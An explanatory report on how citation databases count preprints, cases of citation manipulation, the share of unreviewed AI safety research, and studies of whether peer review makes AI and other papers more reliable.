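| All copies | 19 | 21 | 40 |

Google Scholar shows 40 citations if it groups all three copies as one paper, while OpenAlex shows 20, 15 and 5 if it lists them as three separate works. If the Zenodo record was added in the November 2025 rebuild, an ordinary OpenAlex search also leaves out that record and its five citations.

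Scopus shows 14 citations because it counts neither citations from preprints nor citations to them. Web of Science shows 14 or 20 for the conference paper, depending on whether the user includes citations from preprints, and lists the arXiv copy separately. These figures assume that both services cover the conference and all 14 peer-reviewed papers that cite the conference version. Each of these counts is correct under the service's own rules.

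Adding up the three OpenAlex records gives the correct total only because no paper cited two copies. If three papers had cited both the arXiv and the conference version, the sum would have been 43. A citing paper can also be counted twice if it appears first as a preprint and then as an article. Getting an accurate total requires combining the lists of citing papers and removing the duplicates.

Splitting a paper's citations across several records makes the paper look less influential than it is, but it can make the author look more productive by raising their h-index. This common measure of a researcher's output is the largest number h for which the researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. If the author has written nothing else, one record with 40 citations gives an h-index of 1, while three records with 20, 15 and 5 citations give an h-index of 3.

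### Preprints written to raise citation counts

Google Scholar counts references from unreviewed papers, so people can post papers just to raise citation counts. *The Google Scholar Experiment* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2013) showed that false papers could increase these counts sharply.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried the same idea with a language model. They invented a researcher at an invented university and had ChatGPT write 20 articles about fake news that cited only one another. They could not register with arXiv to post the articles because they had neither an institutional email address nor an endorsement. The preprint servers Authorea and OSF accepted the articles after two days of moderation, and ResearchGate, a social network for researchers, accepted them immediately.

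Google Scholar credited the invented researcher with 380 citations and an h-index of 19. Twenty papers that each cite the other 19 are enough to produce 380 citations. The researcher became the 36th most cited in Google Scholar's "Fake News" category. Some of the reference lists included papers that the team had never written, and Google Scholar listed those too and counted the citations to them.

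Authorea deleted the articles two weeks later, but their citations stayed in Google Scholar. Someone could therefore post papers, wait for Google Scholar to count their citations and then remove the evidence. The team also bought 50 citations for the invented researcher from a company. These came from five papers, four of them in a journal that mainly covers chemistry, so excluding preprints would not have removed most of the bought citations.

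Ibrahim and colleagues examined five Google Scholar profiles with sudden jumps in citations. In each author's peak year, Scopus lacked on average 96 per cent of the citations that Google Scholar reported, compared with 43 per cent for similar authors with ordinary profiles. They also proposed the c²-index, the largest number n for which n papers each cite the same researcher at least n times. The five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45. In a random sample of 900 researchers from nine disciplines, very few scored above 10 and the highest score was 25.

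A pioneer can have a high score without misconduct, because their papers may all be relevant to the same later work. A high score is more suspicious when the citing papers behind it also supply a large share of the person's citations, so the team multiplied the index by this share. A c²-index of 40 with a share of 10 per cent gives an adjusted score of 4. No Nobel laureate they checked had an adjusted score above 2.

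Later cases suggest that the trade in citations has continued. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, followed a WhatsApp advertisement that offered 100 citations for 300 dollars. Many of the citations to one past client's work came from two fake journals that reached Google Scholar through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. One article dated 2015 discussed ChatGPT, which appeared in 2022. PhilPapers removed both journals within a week of Richardson's post. Richardson wrote that Google had still not removed the bought citations that researchers had exposed a year earlier.

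Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes a recent case in which three researchers found a rewritten copy of their arXiv computer science preprint on another preprint server, SSRN, under six invented names. The copy's reference list included many irrelevant works. One frequently cited researcher had a conference paper with 91 citations. Only four came from the main computing publishers, ACM and IEEE, and the rest came from preprint servers. When one of the three opened the arXiv papers that supposedly cited the conference paper, none of them did. SSRN removed all 15 fakes the three had identified there.

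The researcher who benefited denies any part in the scheme and says he reported the papers himself. Nobody has shown who posted them. Anyone can upload a paper that cites someone else, so a strange citation count is not evidence against the person cited. A rival could even inflate the count to embarrass them.

*Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026) describes a similar use of machine-written papers. The investigation began after one author found an article on Google Scholar falsely listed as their own. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for nonexistent works that other papers already cite.

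None of these studies is about AI safety. They show that manipulation is possible and that people pay for it, but not how common it is in any field. The c²-index detects only people who receive many citations from each of many papers, so it would miss someone who bought a few from each.

### Reading a count, or a missing paper

Google Scholar lists whatever its software identifies as a paper or a reference to one. OpenAlex usually lists a work because a registry or repository supplied a record of it. Neither service judges the research when listing it, and Scopus says that including a preprint does not imply endorsement of its methods or conclusions.

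Clarivate links preprints to their authors' earlier publications in Web of Science, as an "indicator of quality and likelihood of eventual publication". Because this information is about the authors, it gives a careless paper by an established researcher an advantage over a careful first paper by someone unknown. It would therefore be a poor way to choose between two AI safety preprints.

A citation count is more informative if the reader opens some of the citing papers. Those papers may discuss the experiment, repeat it, criticise it, or list it among a hundred irrelevant works. A lower count in Scopus is not suspicious by itself, because authors with ordinary profiles also lost 43 per cent of their citations there. Retraction Watch's researchers warn that a service without conference papers gives an incomplete picture of computer science, where conferences matter as much as journals. Scopus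 has no citation count to compare for a preprint.

A paper's absence from an index is also weak evidence about its reliability. An ordinary OpenAlex search may miss an AI safety paper on Zenodo because the paper is in the expansion, which such searches leave out. The paper may be missing from Scopus because Scopus does not use Zenodo as a source, and from Google Scholar because the PDF is larger than 5 MB.

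## How much AI safety research is unreviewed, and who cites it?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of all AI safety research is unreviewed. The nearest figure covers benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks for testing AI models. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. Of these, 46 existed only as arXiv preprints, more than any single conference had accepted.

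Solanke reports this as 36 per cent of benchmarks, but 46 out of 195 is only 24 per cent. The higher figure would fit if it excludes benchmarks for which the catalogue records no venue, as Solanke's chart of venues does. That would mean about 128 benchmarks have a known venue and 67 don't. The unreviewed share could then be anywhere from 24 per cent, if all 67 passed peer review, to 58 per cent, if none did.

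Some of the 46 may have passed review since Solanke recorded them. Others have become standard tools without review, such as AdvBench, which has more than 2,600 citations. The unreviewed share may be higher for research agendas and philosophical arguments, because benchmarks come with data and results and so are better suited to machine-learning conferences.

### Safety papers at the big conferences

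ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are leading peer-reviewed machine-learning conferences. A language model classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 onwards, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
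| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Far more safety research passes peer review than it did a few years ago. But these counts don't show what share is unreviewed, because there is no matching count of the safety papers that never reached a conference or journal.

The accepted papers are spread very unevenly across topics. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of them, and another 457 are about methods of training models to behave as intended. Only 26 concern policy and governance. Nine are about control, which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were working against its developers. Five are about "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the result.

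Most work on control may be unreviewed, but the topic is young, and the classification gave each paper only one topic, so some control papers may be listed under another.

### What a search of reviewed papers misses

Literature reviews often include only peer-reviewed work because it has passed at least one check, but in AI safety this excludes a lot of research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched Web of Science and Scopus on 1 November 2023 for papers that combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". To catch important preprints, they also followed citations from 11 influential papers. The two searches produced 2,783 candidates, and they kept 383.

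They found that the field's research dealt mostly with practical engineering problems. The largest group of papers covered problems caused by noise and outliers, such as an image classifier failing when a picture is blurred. They therefore argued that AI safety extends older kinds of safety engineering and should not be equated with preventing human extinction.

That argument may be right, but the choice of databases favours it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their search excludes a significant part of the field, including much of arXiv, research by AI companies, and discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Work on extreme risks often appears in those places.

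Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found a different mix of topics when they searched arXiv and company websites for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, with 31 papers, was about making better use of human feedback in training, followed by interpretability with 19. Ten papers were about robustness, the topic closest to Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's largest group. The two studies also differ in the period they cover, whose work they include and how they define safety, so peer review alone cannot explain the difference in their results.

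Including arXiv doesn't guarantee a complete search either. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their first version because a fault in the code they used had left out relevant arXiv papers. Counts of preprints also miss the safety research that companies keep to themselves. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies do this because the research could help competitors or attackers, or because writing a paper takes time.

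A review can also include preprints but treat them with care. Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, analysed 167 papers on the harms of large AI models. They searched arXiv and four other databases and found that preprints were prevalent in the results, though they give no number. They used the papers to identify the harms that worried researchers, and warned readers to interpret the preprints' findings with caution. A preprint is good evidence that somebody has raised a concern, even if its results turn out to be wrong.

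There appears to be no count of AI safety papers on Zenodo. Making one would be hard because a search for "AI safety" would also return datasets, slides and code, and some of the papers would be copies of work on arXiv. Web of Science and Scopus do not list Zenodo among their preprint sources, so a review like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's would normally miss a paper that exists only on Zenodo.

### Evidence for regulators

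Preprints on AI reach regulators as well as researchers. US government agencies usually have to invite and consider public comments before they decide on a regulation. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the evidence in such comments. They gathered 13,698 responses to 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without readable text.

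A language model extracted the citations. On hand-annotated test documents, it found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations, and about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct. The team then looked up each cited research article and recorded whether it had passed peer review by the day the comment arrived.

Preprints made up 1,867 of the 4,451 citations to research articles, or 41.9 per cent. Every type of commenter cited them, including companies and universities, and the share ranged from 26 per cent in comments by trade associations and coalitions to 51 per cent in those by civil society groups. But once Tran and colleagues allowed for the length of the comments and for differences between individual organisations, no type of commenter stood out.

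Companies did cite preprints more often than universities when citing their own organisation's research. Preprints made up 75 of the companies' 117 such citations (64 per cent) and 178 of the universities' 462 (39 per cent). An agency that relies on a company's comment may therefore be relying on in-house research that no outsider has reviewed. Tran and colleagues present this as an exploratory result for others to follow up, and 117 citations is a small number.

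The study covers AI regulation in general, not just safety. It shows what people sent to the agencies, but not whether any official read the preprints or changed a rule because of them.

### Preprints in AI policy papers

Academic papers on AI policy cite preprints too. In *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) searched Web of Science for papers from the United States, Europe and South Korea with the keywords "AI" and "policy", and counted how many cited at least one arXiv preprint.

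| Year | United States | Europe | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | 31.4% | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| 2020 | 28.5% | 22.0% | 24.7% |
| 2021 | 43.6% | 31.3% | 41.3% |
| 2023 | 50.4% | 40.9% | 44.9% |
| 2024 | 37.8% | 38.4% | 42.2% |

The 2024 figures are close to the 41.9 per cent in the public comments, but they measure something different. Tran and colleagues counted citations, while Suh and colleagues counted papers, so a paper with 80 references counts in full even if only one of them is to arXiv.

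The search may also have caught papers unrelated to government. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, a "policy" is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. Reinforcement learning papers cite arXiv heavily and could have raised the percentages.

Suh and colleagues attribute much of the rise to the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT, but ran no statistical tests. The American share fell in 2020, when the pandemic began, and all three shares fell in 2024, after ChatGPT had become familiar. The paper is also inconsistent in places. Its text gives the European share for 2024 as 48.1 per cent, but its counts (633 of 1,647 papers) give 38.4 per cent. The table above uses the counts.

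### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* after a 2023 summit in Britain, to provide a scientific basis for decisions about AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, which draws on evidence published before December 2025. BISI's summary, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gives the number of references as 1,451.

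References do not have to be peer reviewed to be included. Of the 93 references numbered 22 to 114, 48 link to arXiv. All 93 are from the introductory chapter on how AI works, so the proportion may differ in the chapters on risks.

Some of the 48 have been reviewed. A 2014 paper on machine translation by Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio is listed as an arXiv paper, although the ICLR conference accepted it in 2015. One study of the licences on training data appears twice, as an arXiv preprint and, under a shorter title, as an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Counting every arXiv reference as unreviewed would therefore overstate the unreviewed share.

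The report puts an asterisk beside some of its references, mostly those to work from AI companies. Readers can use the asterisks to see whether a developer is describing its own product, but not whether a reference has passed peer review, because 29 of those 48 arXiv references have no asterisk and several company web pages have one.

The report itself goes through several rounds of review. Outside specialists read the early drafts, then a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations comments on the full text, as do senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. These reviewers can object if the authors rely too heavily on a weak preprint, but someone reviewing a whole chapter will rarely examine each cited experiment as closely as a referee for that paper would.

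### Journals that cite preprints nobody published

In *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, Miura and Sakata (2026) studied how often journals cite preprints that no journal goes on to publish. They call a preprint "curated" if a peer-reviewed journal later publishes it, and "non-curated" if none has done so after at least two years. Their data cover about three million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv, medRxiv and three archives used mainly by social scientists and psychologists. The citing articles come from long-established journals with in-house editors, chiefly in biology and medicine.

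The number of preprints has risen, so a rise in citations to them would prove little by itself. Miura and Sakata therefore compared the citations with a null model, which calculates what would happen if authors did not care whether they cited a preprint or a journal article.

1. For each year, list everything the journals could plausibly have cited, and work out what fraction of it is preprints. This is the expected rate.
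2. Work out what fraction of the journals' actual references go to preprints. This is the observed rate.
3. Divide the observed rate by the expected rate.

A result of 1 means that authors are indifferent to whether a paper is a preprint. If preprints make up 10 per cent of the available literature but receive only 1 per cent of the references, the ratio is 0.1, and authors are citing preprints a tenth as often as they would if they were indifferent. Miura and Sakata calculated this ratio separately for curated and non-curated preprints.

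The journals cited preprints 10 to 20 times less often than the model predicted, so biologists still strongly prefer journal articles. The ratio of actual to predicted citations rose from 2014 to a peak in 2021 for both curated and non-curated preprints, then fell to about half that level by 2022. In 2021, more than 18 per cent of the articles cited at least one curated preprint and nearly 19 per cent cited at least one non-curated preprint.

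Miura and Sakata tested several other explanations for the long rise. The median age of cited preprints stayed at about one and a half to two years, whereas it should have dropped if authors were merely citing newer work while it waited for a journal. Since 2017, the most cited 1 per cent of non-curated preprints have received a steady 10 per cent or so of the citations, a share that should have grown if a few famous preprints were responsible. The rise also persisted when Miura and Sakata excluded articles about COVID-19.

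They conclude that authors have come to trust preprints as a form of publication, and they point to a jump in citations after Crossref created a separate category for preprints in late 2016. They argue that better visibility cannot be the cause, because citations did not rise when arXiv's papers received DOIs in 2021 and 2022. This argument is weaker than the rest, because biologists mostly post on bioRxiv and a change at arXiv would make little difference to what they cite.

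None of this shows how machine-learning or AI safety papers treat preprints. Computing is more relaxed about preprints, so the ratio there is probably higher, but confirming that would require repeating the calculation with conference papers.

### How many preprints does a journal or conference publish later?

Miura and Sakata give a rate of 69.6 per cent for arXiv as a whole. Other figures are well above or below that, and even their own data give three different rates.

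| Preprints | Later published | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| All of arXiv | 46.5% | arXiv's own records |
| All of arXiv | 62% | Records plus matching by title, all papers together |
| All of arXiv | 69.6% | Records plus matching by title, average of yearly rates to 2022 |
| Computer science on arXiv | About 77% | An earlier estimate by Lin and colleagues |
| Preprints cited in US comments on AI | 43.5% | Status when Tran and colleagues checked |

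The lowest figure for arXiv includes only papers whose authors have entered the journal's DOI. To find the missing links, Miura and Sakata looked for journal articles with the same first author and a similar title. They doubled the number of words the two titles share, divided that by the total number of words in both, and counted any score above 0.3 as a match. This added 556,639 published preprints across the six archives.

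The threshold is stricter than in the study that inspired the method, but still loose. For example, the invented titles "Detecting deception in large language models" and "Evaluating honesty in large language models" share four of their six words, so they score 8 divided by 12, or 0.67. If one person had led both studies, the program would treat them as a single paper. Such errors raise the publication rate.

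The 62 and 69.6 per cent figures differ because they are averaged differently. The lower figure is the number of published preprints divided by the number of all preprints, including recent ones that journals may still be considering. The higher figure is the average of the yearly rates up to the end of 2022, so even the latest of these papers had about two years to be published. Each year counts equally, so a year in the 1990s with few papers weighs as much as 2022.

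The estimates also depend on what counts as publication, especially in AI. Miura and Sakata looked for journal articles, but most machine-learning research appears at conferences, so they could have counted a paper accepted by NeurIPS as unpublished. Lin and colleagues' estimate of 77 per cent, quoted in *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers peer-reviewed venues in general. Tran and colleagues quote 66 per cent for computer science. The two figures probably come from the same study, with the higher one including preprints whose titles changed before publication.

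Of the 921 different preprints cited in the public comments, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, the lowest of these rates. Many of the preprints were recent when Tran and colleagues checked, so the number should rise. Nobody seems to have calculated a rate for AI safety preprints alone, and of the figures here, this one covers the research closest to what AI safety readers use.

A paper may lack a published version for reasons other than rejection. Its authors may never have submitted it, or a doctoral student may have left research before revising it. Miura and Sakata cite the mathematician Grigori Perelman, who posted three papers on arXiv in 2002 and 2003 and never sent them to a journal. The papers proved the Poincaré conjecture, which was about a century old, and have more than 6,000 citations.

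### Why researchers post preprints and cite them

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on AI, human-computer interaction or both, for about an hour each. Eight were students, five were professors, one was a postdoctoral researcher and one was a software engineer. The team recruited most of them by writing to them directly. Such a group can show what reasons people have, but not how common each reason is. The team also did not select participants for work on AI safety.

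Thirteen of the 15 participants mentioned visibility. A large conference releases thousands of papers at once, and a preprint posted some weeks earlier has less competition. One professor had recruited a doctoral student who had read her work on arXiv. Another participant's most cited paper was a workshop paper that existed only as a preprint, because the workshop did not publish proceedings. Several also posted preprints to avoid losing citations during review, when other authors who need something to cite will cite a competitor's paper instead.

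Preprints are also dated, which matters because conferences reward the first team to report a result. One participant remembered two very similar papers that reached arXiv two days apart. Without those dates, either team could have seemed to have copied the other.

Many participants were also unhappy with peer review. Seven complained that it took too long. One professor's paper spent two years in review and was then rejected after minor revisions. Eleven criticised the quality or strictness of the reviews, which could be short, careless or written by someone from the wrong field. Interdisciplinary papers did especially badly. A student working on AI and law said that reviewers from each discipline sent him to the other. Conferences would not take his three-page policy briefs, he said, so he put them on arXiv and his own blog. Since October 2025, arXiv's rule on position papers may have kept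 some briefs like these off the site.

Free access helps explain why people outside universities cite preprints. Another professor noted that lawmakers often don't subscribe to the journals. Tran and colleagues suggest the same reason for the preprints cited in public comments. A campaign group can read and link to an arXiv paper for free, and so can the official who checks the reference.

Custom also influences whether researchers post preprints. Nine participants described posting them as normal in their field, and one had picked up the habit from her adviser without ever discussing it. Custom in other fields can discourage posting. A participant who had trained in biotechnology said her adviser there had not let her post her master's thesis.

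### The case against

Ten of the same 15 people worried about the lack of quality control. They described papers that claimed too much, were plainly unfinished, or had gone to arXiv because no conference would accept them. The most experienced participant, a professor with more than 30 years in research, said there was "a lot of garbage on arXiv". Another resented being told to cite a preprint that she thought reviewers would have rejected nine times out of ten.

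Solanke objects that if hundreds of teams adopt a flawed benchmark before anyone reviews it, the flaw spreads into all their results. This is a stronger argument against relying on a preprint than against posting one, since posting also gives critics a chance to find the mistake early.

Preprints can also weaken peer review. Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers so that reputation doesn't influence their judgment, but a reviewer who searches for the title may find the names on arXiv. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which more than a third of reviewers at two leading computer science conferences admitted to searching online for papers they had been assigned. Some participants feared that this favours well-known groups. Conferences have nonetheless become more permissive. The computational linguistics association ACL, for example, has dropped its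 rule against authors posting or advertising a paper in the period before submission.

The professor who complained about garbage also said that Google Scholar tends to show the arXiv copy of her papers instead of the reviewed one. Google Scholar's stated practice is to favor the reviewed copy if its software can read the publisher's full text, so paywalls or badly coded pages may be to blame. Readers who see only the arXiv copy can cite a superseded draft and never learn that the paper passed review.

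The speed that makes preprints attractive can also wear people down. One doctoral student said researchers used to spend a year on a good problem but now had to look for easy results or give up on a topic. Preprints are only one cause. There are also more researchers, AI is advancing faster, and a steady stream of new papers on social media adds to the pressure.

Despite these complaints, eight of the 15 thought neither preprints nor published papers were better by default. Some had seen excellent preprints, and some had seen journals that would publish anything for a fee.

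## Are peer-reviewed AI papers more reliable than preprints?

Peer-reviewed AI papers are probably somewhat more reliable than preprints on average, but nobody appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would compare the number of mistakes in a sample of AI papers that passed peer review with the number in a similar sample that never did.

Existing studies address narrower questions than this one. Researchers have measured whether reviewers agree, compared preprints with their published versions, and tried to reproduce the results of reviewed papers. The work on agreement and reproduction comes mostly from machine learning, and the comparisons of versions mostly from physics, biology and medicine. None of these studies covers AI safety papers separately.

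### Two committees judge the same papers

NeurIPS has twice tested its reviewing by giving the same papers to two committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, describe that year's test in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly selected about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

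By 2021 NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions, and that year's chairs repeated the test. They copied a tenth of the papers and gave each copy its own reviewers and chairs, without telling them about the experiment (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). In the table below, committee A handled the original of each paper and committee B the copy. The results cover 882 papers.

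| | B accepted | B did not accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepted | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| A did not accept | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

These figures show how far one committee's decision predicts the other's.

1. Committee A accepted 206 papers, and B accepted 99 of those, or 48 per cent.
2. Committee A did not accept 676 papers, and B accepted 96 of those, or 14 per cent.
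3. Starting with B instead of A gives 51 and 16 per cent.
4. Combining both directions gives 49 and 15 per cent.

A committee was therefore about 3.3 times as likely to accept a paper that the other committee accepted as one that the other did not. The 580 papers in the table include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Leaving those out lowers the ratio to about 2.7.

Two committees reviewing the same submissions accepted 206 and 195 papers, and 99 papers were accepted by both. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed on about 46, so acceptance does carry some information, but it is weak. With other reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected, and about one in seven of the rejected papers would have been accepted.

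Conference honours are even weaker evidence. NeurIPS selects some accepted papers for a talk or a "spotlight". One committee selected 29 papers and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Some authors put more effort into answering whichever set of reviews was kinder, a flaw in the experiment that may have affected the results. For 50 papers, authors replied only to the committee that gave the higher average score.

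### What reviewers disagree about

Most of the disagreement seems to have been about whether a paper was good enough to accept, not whether it was correct. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs who had handled the disputed papers to look at the other committee's reviews. The chairs called the paper borderline in 48 per cent of their answers, stood by their own committee in 45 per cent, and thought the other committee had been right in 7 per cent.

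Sometimes, though, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a faulty method or very similar earlier work. NeurIPS normally accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless there was a fatal flaw, meaning a mistake in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. It rejected four of the 203 disputed papers for this reason. All four would have been accepted if the more favourable committee had been the only one to review them.

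Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the disagreement in about 6,000 individual scores from 2014. They treated each score as a sum:

score = shared opinion of the paper + the reviewer's general generosity + the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper

The variance, a measure of spread, was 1.28 for the shared opinion, 1.27 for personal opinion and 0.24 for generosity. After correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, personal opinion therefore accounted for half of the remaining variation (1.27 out of 2.55). In a simulation with three such reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted about 63 per cent of the papers the first had accepted. The real figure was about 50 per cent, which is within the margin of error for so few papers.

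Cortes and Lawrence use the term "objective quality" for the part of a review score that reviewers share, but reviewers can share a bad criterion. If both committees picked papers by the length of their reference lists, an example Cortes and Lawrence give, they would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Whether reviewers agree is therefore not evidence of whether a paper is right.

Acceptance decisions also depend on more than correctness. The 2021 review form covered originality, quality, clarity and significance. A careful AI safety paper that repeats an earlier test of deception and gets the same result might be correct and still be rejected in favor of more original work. Reviewers also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, and any rating from 1 to 3 meant that they had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details, so a committee could accept a paper even if none of its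 reviewers had worked through the proofs.

Reviewers seem better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to its accepted papers and found almost no correlation with the reviewers' scores (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also traced 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, and among these, papers with lower scores tended to have fewer citations. Citations measure influence rather than correctness, and a correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high. Still, the results fit a process that removes many poor papers and then chooses among the rest partly by luck.

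### Are the reviews getting worse?

The committees in the NeurIPS experiments disagreed about 26 per cent of the papers in 2014 and 23 per cent in 2021. These results don't support the belief, held by many researchers, that reviewing has deteriorated as conferences have grown.

Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, studied the text of reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for computational linguistics conferences. They measured how much each review contained, how clear its instructions to the authors were, and how closely its comments were tied to particular parts of the paper. The typical review showed no consistent decline from year to year or at any one venue.

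Those qualities make a review useful to authors and editors, but a long review with precise requests can still miss a bug that invalidates the results. A median could also stay level while the worst reviews got worse. Language models readily produce long, specific text full of requests, so reviewers' use of AI could keep these measures high even if they read papers less carefully.

Reviewers now commonly use language models. Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *ARA*, cite survey evidence that about 19 per cent of reviewers reported using them in 2025 and more than 50 per cent in 2026. The figures may not come from comparable groups of reviewers, and "using" a model can mean anything from correcting the grammar to having it write the whole review.

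There is some evidence that AI reviewers are too generous. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) cites a study in which language models gave a set of AI-generated papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave them 3.8. In another, an automated reviewer accepted 10 of 45 papers written by AI research systems, but 59 per cent of the human reviews of those ten pointed out fabricated or unsupported claims. Both results are about AI-written papers, and models may be better at judging papers by people. Still, a reviewer who lets a model decide is probably applying a lower standard than the conference intended.

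Researchers are divided over official AI-generated reviews. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,385 people who had taken part in machine-learning conferences, in which 44 per cent supported such reviews and 56 per cent opposed them.

### How much papers change before publication

If reviewers find many mistakes, published papers should differ from their preprints. *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (Klein, Farb and colleagues, 2018), the largest such comparison, matched about 12,000 arXiv papers with their journal versions and found few differences. More than half of the articles came from a single journal, Physics Letters B, so the results mostly describe physics.

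One of their measures compares how often the important words occur in the two texts, with 1 meaning the same proportions and 0 meaning nothing in common. Of the 9,399 pairs whose main text they could compare, 80 per cent scored at least 0.9. On a stricter measure, which counts every added, deleted or replaced character, only 34 per cent scored that high. Authors or editors had evidently changed many sentences while keeping the vocabulary. Ninety per cent of the preprints had gone online before the journal version, so arXiv was not simply holding copies of finished articles.

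Similar wording doesn't guarantee a similar result, however. Moving a decimal point could overturn a paper's conclusion and leave its score almost unchanged.

Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles*, had people read the papers instead. Three evaluators checked each version of 56 papers, the preprint on the biology server bioRxiv and the published article, for information a reader needs, such as the statistical test used or the source of the animals.

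The average score rose by 4.7 points, from 67.6 to 72.3 per cent, which is about one more item on a checklist of about 26. The score fell in 15 of the 56 pairs. The clearest improvement was in conflict-of-interest statements, which appeared in 46 per cent of the preprints and 84 per cent of the published versions. Journals usually require these statements at submission, so the increase may not be due to reviewers. Without that item, the average gain is 3.3 points.

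A well-reported paper can still reach a wrong conclusion. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing whether conclusions were correct by comparing the abstracts of 184 preprints in biology and medicine with the published abstracts. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2 per cent of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2 per cent of the others. Only one published version contradicted its preprint. Some of the substantial changes involved very few words, which confirms that counting words is a poor way to look for corrections.

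The pattern is similar for clinical trials. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covers 119 trials that appeared first as preprints and then in journals. The two versions differed in outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions for 55 per cent of the trials, but the main conclusion changed in only two trials.

Peer review may not have caused all these changes. Authors also get comments from colleagues, collect more data and notice their own mistakes. Some preprints have already been reviewed at another journal, so they may include improvements that a reviewer suggested. Brierley and colleagues cite a survey in which 86 per cent of bioRxiv authors said they had posted before receiving reviews from their first-choice journal.

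No machine-learning study appears to check whether conclusions change in this way. The nearest equivalent, *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026), compared drafts submitted to EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language technology, with the final versions. It measured the share of words that would have to change to turn one text into the other. The median was 31 per cent for methods and results and 13 per cent for introductions and conclusions. Papers with middling or low initial review scores also tended to change more in length.

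This suggests that AI researchers do more than polish the wording of their papers. But the draft they submit is not always the preprint they posted, and Lu's measure can't distinguish a corrected mistake from an extra experiment or a rewritten paragraph.

Lu also had four language models score both versions. The average scores barely differed until Lu removed the authors' names from the final versions. The larger model from each of two families then rated the final papers slightly higher, by 0.12 and 0.07 points, while the two smaller models' scores showed no clear difference. Because AI reviewers are unreliable, this is only weak evidence that the papers had improved.

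### The preprints these comparisons leave out

All these comparisons match preprints with their published versions, so they leave out the papers that reviewers rejected, which may contain the worst mistakes.

Suppose researchers post 100 preprints and 21 of them reach a wrong conclusion. Journals publish 70 of the 100, including nine of the wrong ones. Reviewers get the authors to correct four of these nine but miss the errors in the other five. The remaining 12 wrong preprints are among the 30 that no journal publishes.

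| | Preprints | Wrong as posted | Wrong when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later published | 70 | 9 | 5 |
| Never published | 30 | 12 | – |
| All | 100 | 21 | – |

Of the preprints, 21 per cent were wrong, compared with 7 per cent of the published papers. Most of the benefit of review came from rejecting papers, which a comparison of the 70 pairs of preprints and published versions cannot detect. The comparison would show a changed conclusion in only four pairs, or 6 per cent, and would miss the five mistakes that appear in both versions. Someone who relied on it might wrongly conclude that preprints are nearly always right and that review achieves little.

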